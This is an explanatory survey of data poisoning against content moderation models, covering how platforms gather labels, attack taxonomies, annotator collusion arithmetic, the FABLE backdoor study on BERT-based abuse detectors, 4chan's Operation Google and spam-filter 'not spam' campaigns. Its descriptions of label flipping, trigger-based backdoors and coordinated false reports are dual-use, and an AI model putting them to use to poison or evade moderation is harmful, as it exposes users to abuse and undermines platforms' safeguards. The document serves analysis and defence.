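# Data poisoning of content moderation models

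## How moderation models learn what is acceptable

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages, images and videos may stay on an online platform. Large platforms carry too much content for people to moderate alone. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform, reported 6.1 billion chat messages a day and estimated that moderating at that scale and speed by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock. Platforms therefore rely on moderation classifiers, models that score content against the rules so that the platform can remove, restrict or allow it.

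A classifier learns to assign those scores from examples that people or other models have already judged, so anyone who can influence the examples has some influence over the scores. Data poisoning is the deliberate use of that influence. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns, for instance, to accept a kind of harassment it used to catch. The seriousness of the threat depends a good deal on where a platform normally gets its examples.

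### One post's path

A classifier might give a comment that mocks a stranger's religion a score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, as an estimate of how likely it is to break the rule on hate speech. The score alone does not determine what happens to the comment. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that only makes the prediction, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer.

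The second system needs thresholds, cut-off scores that trigger an action. A platform might delete everything above 0.95, queue everything from 0.60 to 0.95 for review and let the rest through (the numbers are only for illustration). Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta's AI group, reduce the decision to one line. For a policy P and a piece of content C, flag the content if

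p(violation | P, C) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. They choose τ with a validation set, a batch of labelled posts kept out of training, so that the errors come out at the level the platform wants. Labelled data thus enters twice, once to shape the scores and once more to decide where the cut falls.

With a score of 0.74, the comment goes to a reviewer's queue. The reviewer finds that it breaks a policy and marks which one. This decision determines what happens to the comment and also produces a label, the verdict ("harmful" or "acceptable") attached to a training example. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) states that reviewers train the technology when they make decisions. If the commenter appeals, someone looks again and may reverse the decision. Roblox adds such overturned decisions to its dataset so that the system gets similar cases right next time.

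If the score had been 0.30, the comment would have been published without review, and perhaps only a complaint from another user would have led to one. Roblox also takes training examples from user reports, which organised groups can abuse.

### Two ways of being wrong

A classifier can accept a harmful post, which is a false negative, or flag an acceptable one, which is a false positive. Here is how a made-up classifier might do on 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them harmful:

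| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Acceptable posts | 180 (false positives) | 8,820 | 9,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 900 out of 1,080, or 83%. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones.

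Real traffic is harder to moderate than this example because harmful posts are rarer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. If the made-up classifier kept its error rates on 10,000 such posts, it would catch 243 of 270 harmful posts and wrongly flag about 195 others, so nearly half its flags would be mistakes. This gives a platform a strong reason to raise the threshold, but doing so increases false negatives.

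Bluesky's own moderation system is very cautious about flagging posts. Everything it flagged in the random sample was harmful, but its recall was only 12%. The best model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 3.5, reached a recall of 67% with a precision of 55%. These percentages rest on fewer than thirty harmful posts, so a single post changes recall by about four points, but that is too little to explain the gap between the two systems. The researchers also selected 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not acted on but that closely resembled posts it had. About 35% of them were unsafe.

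Roblox trains its moderation systems to miss fewer violations, even though this means removing some content that breaks no rule. It then works to reduce those false positives.

### Why platforms keep retraining

A classifier becomes less accurate over time, mostly because people change how they write. Roblox says its users constantly come up with new slang, trends and ways around the filters. Some of these changes are hard for outsiders to spot. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, documented an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews, because the words sound alike. A filter trained before that usage spread would not have learned to treat the emoji as a warning sign, and most uses of it are still harmless. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) lists spam, hate speech and misinformation among the kinds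 of content that change often enough to need continued monitoring after a model goes live.

Platforms also revise their policies as products, norms and laws change. The policies are long. Majumdar and colleagues count about 26,000 words in Meta's and about 3,000 in Bluesky's. In principle, revising a rule requires relabelling every old example it affects. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), writing from the audio platform Spotify, note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that this is often impractical. Annotators also disagree with one another. A training set can therefore contain contradictory labels even when nobody has tampered with it, which can make an attacker's labels harder to identify.

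New expert labels would be the cleanest remedy, but they take a long time to produce. At Meta, according to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who go on to produce a few hundred labels a week. Expanding from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several more months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold.

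Platforms train moderation models on data from their own daily operations. Meta says it uses the information from every reviewer decision to train its technology. Roblox combines several sources: overturned appeals, user reports, attacks staged by its own testers, posts the current model classified with low confidence, and artificial examples that a language model writes and labels, in the millions if needed.

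When a platform retrains its moderation model on past decisions, the current model affects which examples the next one learns from. Posts with middling scores go to reviewers, who label them. Posts that the model confidently accepts are published, usually without anyone labeling them. If the model has a blind spot, the examples that would correct it arrive only when users complain or the platform happens to sample the right posts. Wrong decisions that nobody overturns can also enter the training set, with nothing to distinguish them from correct ones.

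Roblox tests its human labellers against a "golden set" of examples that its policy experts pick by hand. It also gives the same examples to several people, and if their labels agree less than 80% of the time, it reviews the policy or the staff's training. That is a sensible threshold for judging whether a rule is clear, but it still leaves a fair amount of honest disagreement in the data.

### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

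The older of the two designs now in use learns the rules entirely from labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trains the classifier for its own moderation service. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content and label them under a written policy, and the classifier learns what the unsafe ones have in common. The policy text is never part of the classifier's input, so it learns whatever rules the labels imply. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain it.

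The main things that can change such a classifier's behaviour are therefore its labelled examples and the validation posts used to set its threshold. The training procedure treats a label the same way whether it came from a reviewer, an appeal or another model, and labels from models are common. Besides its synthetic examples, Roblox uses distillation, in which a small, fast model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large, slow one. The small model therefore learns any mistake the large one makes consistently as if it were correct.

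Palla and colleagues point out that a big labelled dataset has redundancy, so scattered human errors tend to average out. This offers less protection against mistakes that all lean the same way on the same narrow kind of post, because they do not cancel each other out.

### Language models that read the policy

In the newer design, a general-purpose language model receives a post and the written policy, and judges whether the post complies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers change the rule by editing the policy text. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a much smaller model of the same type, which they say turns a machine learning task into a policy-writing task.

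Meta is the largest platform to move this way. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* reports that Meta had begun using language models for a "second opinion" by January 2025. In March 2026, Meta announced a broader shift to tools that Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes as based on large language models. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is now studying how such systems compare with classifiers and human review.

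A model of this type has training data worth poisoning, for two reasons.

The prompt usually contains examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four to six short labelled cases close to the line between allowed and forbidden. With so few, a bad example isn't averaged out as it could be in a large dataset. Majumdar and colleagues measured how much examples can change a model's verdicts. They gave Google's open model Gemma 4 either Bluesky's full written policy or a set of past moderation decisions, with ten for each category of harm plus ten acceptable posts. On the random posts, its recall was 67% with the policy and 92% with the decisions, while its precision fell from 42% to 31%. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, were the same both times.

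Who chooses the examples therefore matters. When a policy team writes six of them by hand, an outsider has little opportunity to influence them. But Majumdar and colleagues also tested a version that automatically fetched the past decisions most similar to each new post. It did worse than a fixed selection, mainly because the models flagged too many posts. A platform that built its prompts this way would feed old verdicts into new ones without a retraining step in between, so it would have no natural point at which to inspect them.

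The other reason is tuning, the extra training that turns a general model into a moderator. OpenAI tuned the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to a text at once and get all of them right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model it was tuned from. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on a few hundred examples often matched or beat ordinary tuning on tens of thousands. With so few examples, each one has more influence on the model, but a few hundred expert labels are also far easier to check one by one. Part of the reward came from another language model that graded the answers,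 so the grader's errors can also affect the tuned model.

A written policy may fail to undo what a model learned in tuning. Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta tuned to a fixed list of harms, caught 42% of the harmful posts in the Bluesky study's random sample when it used its own list, and 50% when it was given Bluesky's policy instead. The general model it came from caught 83% with the same policy. The comparison covers one model on a small sample, but it suggests that editing the prompt will not reliably override bad training.

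### Both designs in one system

Platforms can combine trained classifiers with models that read a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that it is slow and expensive to run. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall, then sends only the content they flag to a policy-reading model. Harmful posts that the classifiers miss never reach the second model, so if the classifiers catch 90% of harmful posts, the whole system can catch at most 90%, however good the second model is. Poisoning the classifiers' training data could therefore still let harmful posts through.

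The supply of human labels is also changing. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already taken over half of Meta's human review requests, with nine in ten planned for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays Meta employees' complaints to the Guardian about wrongful removals, weak handling of languages other than English and review teams cut to as little as half their size. Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since average performance can improve while performance in some languages gets worse.

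As fewer people review posts, a language model's verdicts could replace reviewers' decisions in the training data. The next classifier would then learn the language model's mistakes, and fewer people would be in a position to notice them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people still train the models and that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before letting it make real decisions.

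## What counts as poisoning a moderation model

Poisoning a moderation model is a deliberate attempt to make its verdicts depart from the platform's policy. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, also makes intent part of the definition. A model can learn bad verdicts by accident too, because reviewers disagree, policies change, or it copies another model's mistakes. The term "poisoning" covers attacks that have little in common, along with a few acts that many people would hesitate to call attacks.

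### Three axes

The usual way to sort these attacks comes from research on spam filters. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, place any attack on a learning system on three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack changes the data that the model learns from. An exploratory attack leaves the model as it is and exploits mistakes it already makes.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful content accepted (false negatives). An availability attack stops the system from serving its ordinary users, usually by making it block acceptable content (false positives).
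- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular item, an indiscriminate attack a broad class of them.

That makes eight classes, although the researchers treat each axis, and specificity above all, as a spectrum. Their examples for the first two axes involve email:

| | Spam gets in | Wanted mail fails to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training | Teach the filter that the words of a coming spam campaign are harmless | Teach the filter to block ordinary messages |
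| Attacker changes inputs only | Reword a spam message until it passes | Send spam under a victim's address, so that bounces and complaints bury the victim's real mail |

In one case, a spammer first sends harmless messages that share much of the vocabulary of a planned spam campaign. The filter retrains on them, learns to treat those words as harmless, and then lets the campaign through. This works best on a filter that evaluates each word separately and ignores word order. The filter also has to retrain before the campaign starts.

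Barreno and colleagues write the difference between the two rows as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns a training set X into a classifier f = H(X). The classifier then judges a new set of items E, and the defender's total cost is

Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over the items (x, y) in E

where y is the true label of item x and C is the cost of giving it the verdict f(x). In an exploratory attack, the attacker can raise this cost only by choosing what goes into E. In a causative attack, the attacker also influences X, and through it f itself.

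Normalisation is a change that makes a classifier score a kind of harmful content as acceptable. When someone causes it deliberately, it is a causative integrity attack. Its specificity is intermediate, since the attacker wants a whole kind of post to pass but has no interest in breaking the rest of the classifier. The closest match in the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, is subpopulation poisoning, which affects all items that share certain features. The number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of that group.

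This matters for rare kinds of harm. Suppose that one type of harassment accounts for 1,000 of a million training examples, and that an attacker needs one poisoned example for each honest one. The poisoning rate would be about 0.1%. If the attack then worked perfectly on traffic with the same mix, overall accuracy would fall by no more than 0.1 percentage points. (The one-to-one ratio is only for the arithmetic.)

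The two taxonomies use "availability" differently. For Barreno and colleagues, the word mostly concerns false positives. NIST uses it for poisoning that degrades the whole model, whichever errors result, and classes attacks on selected items as integrity violations. An attack that gets one group's innocent posts flagged is therefore an availability attack in Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy and an integrity attack in NIST's.

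### Goal, knowledge and access

An attacker who wants to normalise a kind of harassment must make the classifier accept it while keeping the classifier's behaviour on other content normal. Otherwise, the platform may notice and retrain the classifier.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An outsider can read a platform's public rules and watch which posts stay up, but normally doesn't know the model's weights, what is in its training set or when it will next be retrained. Barreno and colleagues assume a better informed attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and often part of the training data. They would rather overestimate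 the attacker than underestimate them, which is sensible for designing defences but not for judging how likely an attack is.

Access covers how much of the training data the attacker controls and whether they also control the labels. An annotator chooses labels directly, a user who reports a post or appeals a removal can only try to influence them, and a user who only posts has no say in them. NIST describes label flipping, attaching the wrong label to an example, as an effective targeted attack for anyone who can do it. Attackers who can't must rely on clean-label poisoning, which uses correctly labelled examples. Careful labelling by hand therefore prevents label flipping but not clean-label poisoning.

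### The threat as five premises

For an outsider to normalise harmful content through poisoning, and to have good reason to try, five things have to be true.

1. Outsiders can influence the training data. Their posts, reports or appeals have to reach the training set in some form, as spammers have tried to arrange with Gmail's filter.
2. They can place enough suitable examples. What counts is the number that remains after the platform has sampled its traffic, removed duplicates and overruled bad reports.
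3. The effect survives training alongside honest data. Correctly labelled examples of the same harm will push the model the other way.
4. The poisoned model passes the checks before release.
5. Poisoning pays better than disguising each post.

Later sections test these five premises against the published evidence. The argument holds only if all five are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it were, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%.

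Barreno (2008) found in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a spam filter unusable. A small share of poisoned data can therefore outweigh a large amount of honest data, at least in a simple filter. But the attack worked by getting legitimate mail blocked, which users notice quickly, so the result provides little evidence about whether a poisoned model would pass its checks.

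*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines an earlier step, placing examples in the training data. It measures whether content that outsiders inject into web pages ends up in the training data of language models after crawling, text extraction and filtering. This measurement doesn't show how the content affects a model trained on it.

The last premise comes down to cost. Let K be the cost of a poisoning attempt, p its chance of success, c the extra cost of disguising one post, and n the number of posts that the attacker wants to get through before the platform repairs the model. Poisoning is then the cheaper choice only if

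p × c × n > K

If a poisoning attempt takes 200 hours and works one time in four, and disguising a post takes a minute, the attacker needs more than 48,000 posts before poisoning saves time. A language model that rewrites posts in seconds raises that number. But c includes more than time. Barreno and colleagues point out that a disguised spam message may sell less. Similarly, a disguised insult may hurt less or reach fewer people who understand it. An attacker who mainly wants to embarrass the platform might not care about this comparison.

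### Evasion

Disguising a post is evasion, an exploratory attack on integrity. It happens after training and leaves the model unchanged, so the model still catches the next person who posts the same insult without the disguise. Successful poisoning changes the model so that it lets such posts through no matter who writes them.

Evasion is also easier to start than poisoning, because the attacker can post at any time and often sees quickly whether the post stays up. Poisoning works only if the platform trains on the altered data, and users may have no control over that, as *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out in its study of how users can push back against harmful algorithms.

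Poisoning and evasion can overlap. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns to change its verdict only when a chosen feature is present, then adds that feature to later posts. Evasion can also contaminate training data by accident, if a platform reuses posts that its model accepted as examples of acceptable content. Training and use are harder to separate when a system retrieves past decisions and adds them to a language model's prompt. An attacker who plants a bad decision among them changes no weights but corrupts the examples that guide the verdict, so this is closer to poisoning than to evasion.

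### Honest errors and changing norms

Ordinary labelling mistakes can have the same effect as poison if enough of them lean the same way. The difference is that nobody chose them to do damage. Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li that shows how little an attacker needs when the errors are chosen. If the goal is a classifier that errs on at most a share ε of new items, an attacker with free control over a share β of the training examples can in general prevent it once

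β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 5%, that is 4.8% of the examples, and for 1% it is just under 1%. This is a worst-case theorem about one formal model of learning, and many real systems don't fit that model. It also concerns the overall error rate. An attacker who targets one narrow kind of post may barely need to change that rate.

A fall in accuracy is weak evidence of poisoning, because changes in language can also make a model worse, even when no one has touched its training data. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) tested older hate speech models on a newer set of social media posts, and accuracy fell from 90% to 76%.

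Sometimes the norm changes, and a word that was once an insult becomes a term of pride. An old label may then be wrong even though it was right when a reviewer chose it, and a classifier that learns the new usage is working correctly.

### When the platform changes its mind

A platform can also decide to allow what it used to remove. Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025, and the new text expressly permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Critics may well consider this harmful, but a classifier that starts accepting such posts is following the policy.

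Meta has also ended a blanket ban on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as the Oversight Board recommended after a long review. Meta acknowledged that the word was among the most over-enforced on its platforms.

Either change could look just like normalisation in a before-and-after comparison of the classifier, since a category of posts moves from "harmful" to "acceptable". The changes differ from an attack in who made the decision. Meta says its policy, markets and stakeholder engagement teams all help decide which words count as slurs. A poisoner gets the same kind of result without any authority over the rules.

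### Making innocent posts look harmful

In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of abusive language to make them less accurate and make them treat one demographic group worse than another. In their scenario, one social network plants a spy inside a rival to carry out the attack. The spy has the training data and knows the type of model, but not its weights.

The researchers used two public datasets. Jigsaw Toxicity has 16,672 comments, 27.4% of them toxic, and the groups are Black and White. Sexist Tweets has 6,883 tweets, 17.4% of them sexist, and the groups are women and men. The researchers picked non-abusive training posts associated with the group they call the minority (women, in the tweets), inserted a trigger into each, and flipped the label to "abusive". They did this for three classifiers built on the language model BERT or a relative of it. One of the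 classifiers had extra training to reduce bias.

The gap in the table below is the percentage-point difference between the groups in the share of posts that the classifier flags. The arrows point from the clean model to the poisoned one.

| Classifier | Dataset | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jigsaw Toxicity | 73.6% → 65.2% | 1.5 → 2.0 |
| BERT | Sexist Tweets | 89.0% → 83.8% | 6.6 → 8.3 |
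| HateBERT | Jigsaw Toxicity | 75.9% → 66.0% | 1.7 → 2.5 |
| HateBERT | Sexist Tweets | 89.6% → 83.9% | 7.3 → 12.7 |
| BERT with debiasing | Jigsaw Toxicity | 72.7% → 64.9% | 1.1 → 10.3 |
| BERT with debiasing | Sexist Tweets | 87.3% → 75.2% | 10.8 → 19.2 |

The classifier with protection against bias ended up with the largest gaps. The Jigsaw results are weaker evidence than the tweet results because the clean Jigsaw models were weak to begin with. Two of the three were about as accurate as a model that called every comment acceptable, which would be right about 72.6% of the time.

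It is also hard to tell how much poisoned data an attacker would need. The study's "poisoning ratio" is a share of the non-abusive posts from the targeted group, not of the whole training set, so it isn't comparable with the poisoning rates in most other work.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the attack is difficult to detect, since human checks are expensive and nobody would think of running a grammar checker without knowing what to look for. That may be true of the individual examples, but an accuracy loss of 5 to 12 points in the finished model ought to show up in any routine test.

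One of their side experiments comes closer to normalisation. On Jigsaw, they relabelled abusive posts from the majority group as acceptable, which opened a gap of 9.1 points. The main attack opened a gap of 11.2 points in the same comparison. Oddly, recall was higher after this attack (38%) than after the one that adds "abusive" labels (25%). The direction of the flipped labels evidently doesn't determine which errors a damaged model will make.

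### Intent and effect in hard cases

The definition of poisoning should include intent, because a definition based only on effect would include every consistent labelling mistake and exclude every failed attack. Intent also has practical consequences, since attackers adapt to new defences and people who make honest mistakes don't. But a platform sees only the examples, not the motives behind them. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data. In practice, a platform has to repair the effect first and may never establish the cause.

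Users who sincerely believe that a slur is acceptable, and who agree to report this to the platform together, may be right. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes a case in which Meta removed an Instagram post showing Arabic words used against effeminate men. The post came from an account for discussing queer narratives in Arabic culture. The Board overturned the removal because Meta's policy allows slurs that people use "self-referentially or in an empowering way" (quoted from the decision as reproduced by CYRILLA, a digital rights database). Coordinated appeals against such removals would give the classifier correct labels.

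The same users might also mark the word as acceptable when outsiders shout it at them online. If they think the policy allows this, they are making an honest error, even though all their mistakes are in the same direction. If they know the policy forbids it and hope to change the model anyway, they are poisoning it, even if their cause is sympathetic.

When users coordinate their data to steer a platform's model, researchers may call it algorithmic collective action rather than poisoning. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) says that targeted poisoning is the closest area of security research to this work. *Sync or Sink* (2025) aims to promote socially valuable uses but acknowledges that malicious ones are possible. Valuable and malicious uses share the same mechanism. Defining poisoning by the platform's policy lets the platform decide what counts, but it doesn't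 imply that every act of poisoning is wrong.

Coordination alone does little to show that reports are poisoning, and platforms have set different rules for it. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey, traces Facebook's notion of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to 2018, while Twitter's later rule on coordinated activity depended on whether it led to harm. The EU's Digital Services Act focuses on the complaints themselves. Under the text reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, platforms must warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, then stop processing their submissions for a time. Platforms decide case by case and must consider the sender's intention where they can identify it. The rule could still apply to a sincere but mistaken group, and it probably would not catch a careful poisoner whose reports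 all look plausible.

An annotator who rejects the policy is easier to classify. Objecting openly while still labeling by the rules does no harm to the data. An annotator who knowingly mislabels posts to change the model is poisoning it, much like the spy in FABLE, whether the motive is money or conscience. If the annotator only wants to keep particular posts up and isn't thinking about training, mislabeling them is a breach of the job but not an attack on the model, although the resulting labels may be exactly the same.

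The hardest case is a real one, which its participants called Operation Google. In September 2016, users of /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, began replacing slurs with the names of companies and their products. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw had developed Conversation AI, a set of tools for detecting online abuse. According to Couts, in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, the original plan was to make the tools associate the code words with the slurs, so that Google would censor its own name.

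The planned attack was a causative availability attack, and it didn't need false labels. The posts were hateful, so moderators who labelled them correctly would have supplied the data the attackers needed.

Then people started using the code in earnest. *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* (Kantrowitz) and *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) describe it as a way of getting past moderation, which would make it evasion. The New Statesman described it as an attempt to turn the word "Google" into a slur. If that had succeeded, the word's meaning would have changed, and a good classifier would have had to learn the new one. A single post could serve all three purposes (poisoning, evasion and changing the word's meaning), and its text wouldn't show which one the author intended.

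The operation had little visible effect. Couts expected it to fail, partly because Conversation AI could distinguish racist uses of the code words from ordinary ones. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of /pol/, found that the burst of activity on the board had died down by 26 September, although the code words stayed in use there. On the busiest day on Twitter, the operation's most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of the 3 million tweets in the sample. Earnest use of the code words may have posed a greater risk to a classifier. Any coded posts that a filter accepted could have entered later training data as acceptable examples, and a model trained on them would have missed more hate speech, the opposite of what the organisers intended.

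## How attackers reach the training data, and recorded attempts

Most companies keep outsiders away from the data they train on. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in many industries for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their project's training data, and only 6.6% said anyone could access it. A platform that moderates posts can't keep outsiders away from its data, because its classifier has to learn from text that users write.

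An attacker who controls only the text of posts can do limited damage, because training on a harmful post that reviewers labeled correctly usually helps the classifier catch similar posts. The routes into the training data therefore differ most in how much they let an attacker influence labels.

### User reports and appeals

Email providers have given outsiders unusually direct influence over labels. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) explain in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that filters such as Yahoo Mail's and Gmail's learn from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. A spammer who has accounts with the provider can both write a message and label it. Honest users add few labels to compete with the spammer's. According to *The War Against Spam*, an early Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, many users hardly ever open the spam folder, where they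 would rescue a legitimate message.

Spam that recipients don't report can also corrupt the training data. Taylor and colleagues consider a new kind of spam that fewer than half its recipients mark as spam. If the provider treats the unmarked copies as wanted mail, most of that spam enters the training data with the wrong label. To limit this problem, Google used rules of thumb when sampling messages.

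Social platforms usually let users report a post as harmful but seldom let them vouch that a post is fine. False reports are therefore better suited to getting innocent posts flagged than to getting harmful ones allowed. The nearest equivalent to email's "not spam" button is an appeal, but a reviewer has to agree with the appeal before the label changes. When the reviewer is a language model, as is increasingly the case at Meta, a trick that misleads it once may work on many appeals.

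Either way, the attacker needs many accounts, because a platform can limit each contributor's influence. Accounts are not hard to get. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who forward CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep bots from signing up, to people who solve them for pay or without knowing what they are for. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), writing as Google's anti-abuse research lead, reports a very active black market in accounts and IP addresses.

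### Annotators

An annotator controls labels but normally doesn't choose the posts. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, one participant wrote that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". These employees apparently wanted to protect their jobs, and nothing suggests that they cared which posts a model let through. Only one other participant described poisoning, and the description was vague.

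Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns that a small fraction of annotators could change a model's behaviour systematically. How small depends on the way the platform combines labels. Suppose that 5% of a large workforce colludes and that each post goes to three annotators picked at random, with the majority deciding. The colluders then have a majority on

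3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³ ≈ 0.7%

of posts. In a team of ten who cover a smaller language, three colluders would have a majority on 22 of the 120 possible panels, or 18%. Test items with known answers would catch colluders who mislabel everything. They work less well against someone who mislabels only one narrow kind of post, unless the test set happens to include it.

Volunteers are easier to infiltrate than paid staff, since the attacker only has to sign up. But a platform that relies on volunteers can have several of them review each post.

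### Public datasets and shared models

Much research on hate speech classifiers has used public data. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) lists studies built on 25,000 labelled tweets, 16,000 labelled tweets and 100,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia. Anyone who posted on Twitter or Wikipedia before the data was collected could in principle have supplied text, but they would have had to guess that researchers would collect it, and they had no control over the labels. Once a dataset is published, an attacker has to tamper with a hosted copy or get a new version accepted.

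Public data probably matters most when a classifier is new. Bursztein suggests Jigsaw's public set of toxic comments for new products that have no data of their own. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data. Still, about 17% of participants who kept outsiders away from their training data had taken more than half of it from public sources.

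Attackers can also poison a model that others then reuse. In the same survey, 48.1% of participants had fine-tuned someone else's model on their own data. For the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, researchers have proposed that servers too small to gather enough labels share moderation models or parts of them. This would help honest servers, but a hostile server would control the text, labels and training behind whatever it shared. Hershkovitz points out that the central server in such schemes can't see participants' private data, so it has to judge a contribution by its effect on the model.

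### Labels from other models

When a model labels the training data, the attacker controls only the text. To get a false label, they must first evade the labelling model by finding text it misjudges. The platform must also select those posts for training. Synthetic examples, which a language model both writes and labels, are harder to poison unless the attacker can influence that model or the examples in its prompt.

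Correct labels can cause trouble as well. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tested a spam filter that retrained itself on every message it received, with its own verdict as the label. He fed it extra spam messages that each contained a single random word, and the filter rightly labelled them as spam. The trouble came from how such filters estimate whether a word is typical of spam:

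P(word | spam) = spam messages containing the word / all spam messages

Each extra message without a given spam word lowered the share of spam messages containing that word. For example, a word that appears in 10% of 3,417 spam messages would appear in only 0.1% after 341,700 messages without it were added. The filter's catch rate on real spam fell from 99.8% to just under 97%.

The attack was very inefficient, since Graham-Cumming needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real ones delivered, or about 3,400 for each. He noted that a provider could stop it by purging rare words or by no longer training the filter on every message.

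### Insiders

An employee with the right permissions can control both the text and the labels, and perhaps the test data that would reveal the change. Hershkovitz also counts as insider threats anyone who can alter the scripts that clean the data, and AI agents with standing access to internal data, because an attacker could take over the agents. The main obstacle is ordinary security, which includes restricted permissions, logs and a second person's approval for changes. An insider also risks losing their job and possibly being prosecuted, and is much easier to trace than someone using many throwaway accounts.

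### Attempts on email filters

The best-known attempts to poison a filter used the "not spam" button. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

He doesn't say whether any of them worked, how many reports or accounts were involved, or who the groups were. He also doesn't say whether the false reports reached the training data or Google discarded them first. The purpose of the attempts is a little uncertain too. Taylor and colleagues describe a reputation score that Gmail kept for each sender and updated from "Not Spam" clicks, sometimes very quickly. If Gmail still worked that way, the same clicks could have raised a spammer's score without changing what the filter had learned about the text.

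In an older case, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others, accusing them of opening millions of Hotmail accounts and hiring people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, 2010). Mizhen had agreed to pay Microsoft $2 million to settle an earlier spam suit, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010).

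MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that the accounts allegedly moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of the junk folder. An associate of Mizhen then cited those statistics to Microsoft as proof that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages. These are Microsoft's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. If they are accurate, the scheme worked because someone at Microsoft trusted corrupted statistics, which makes it closer to a fraudulent appeal than to training a model on corrupted data.

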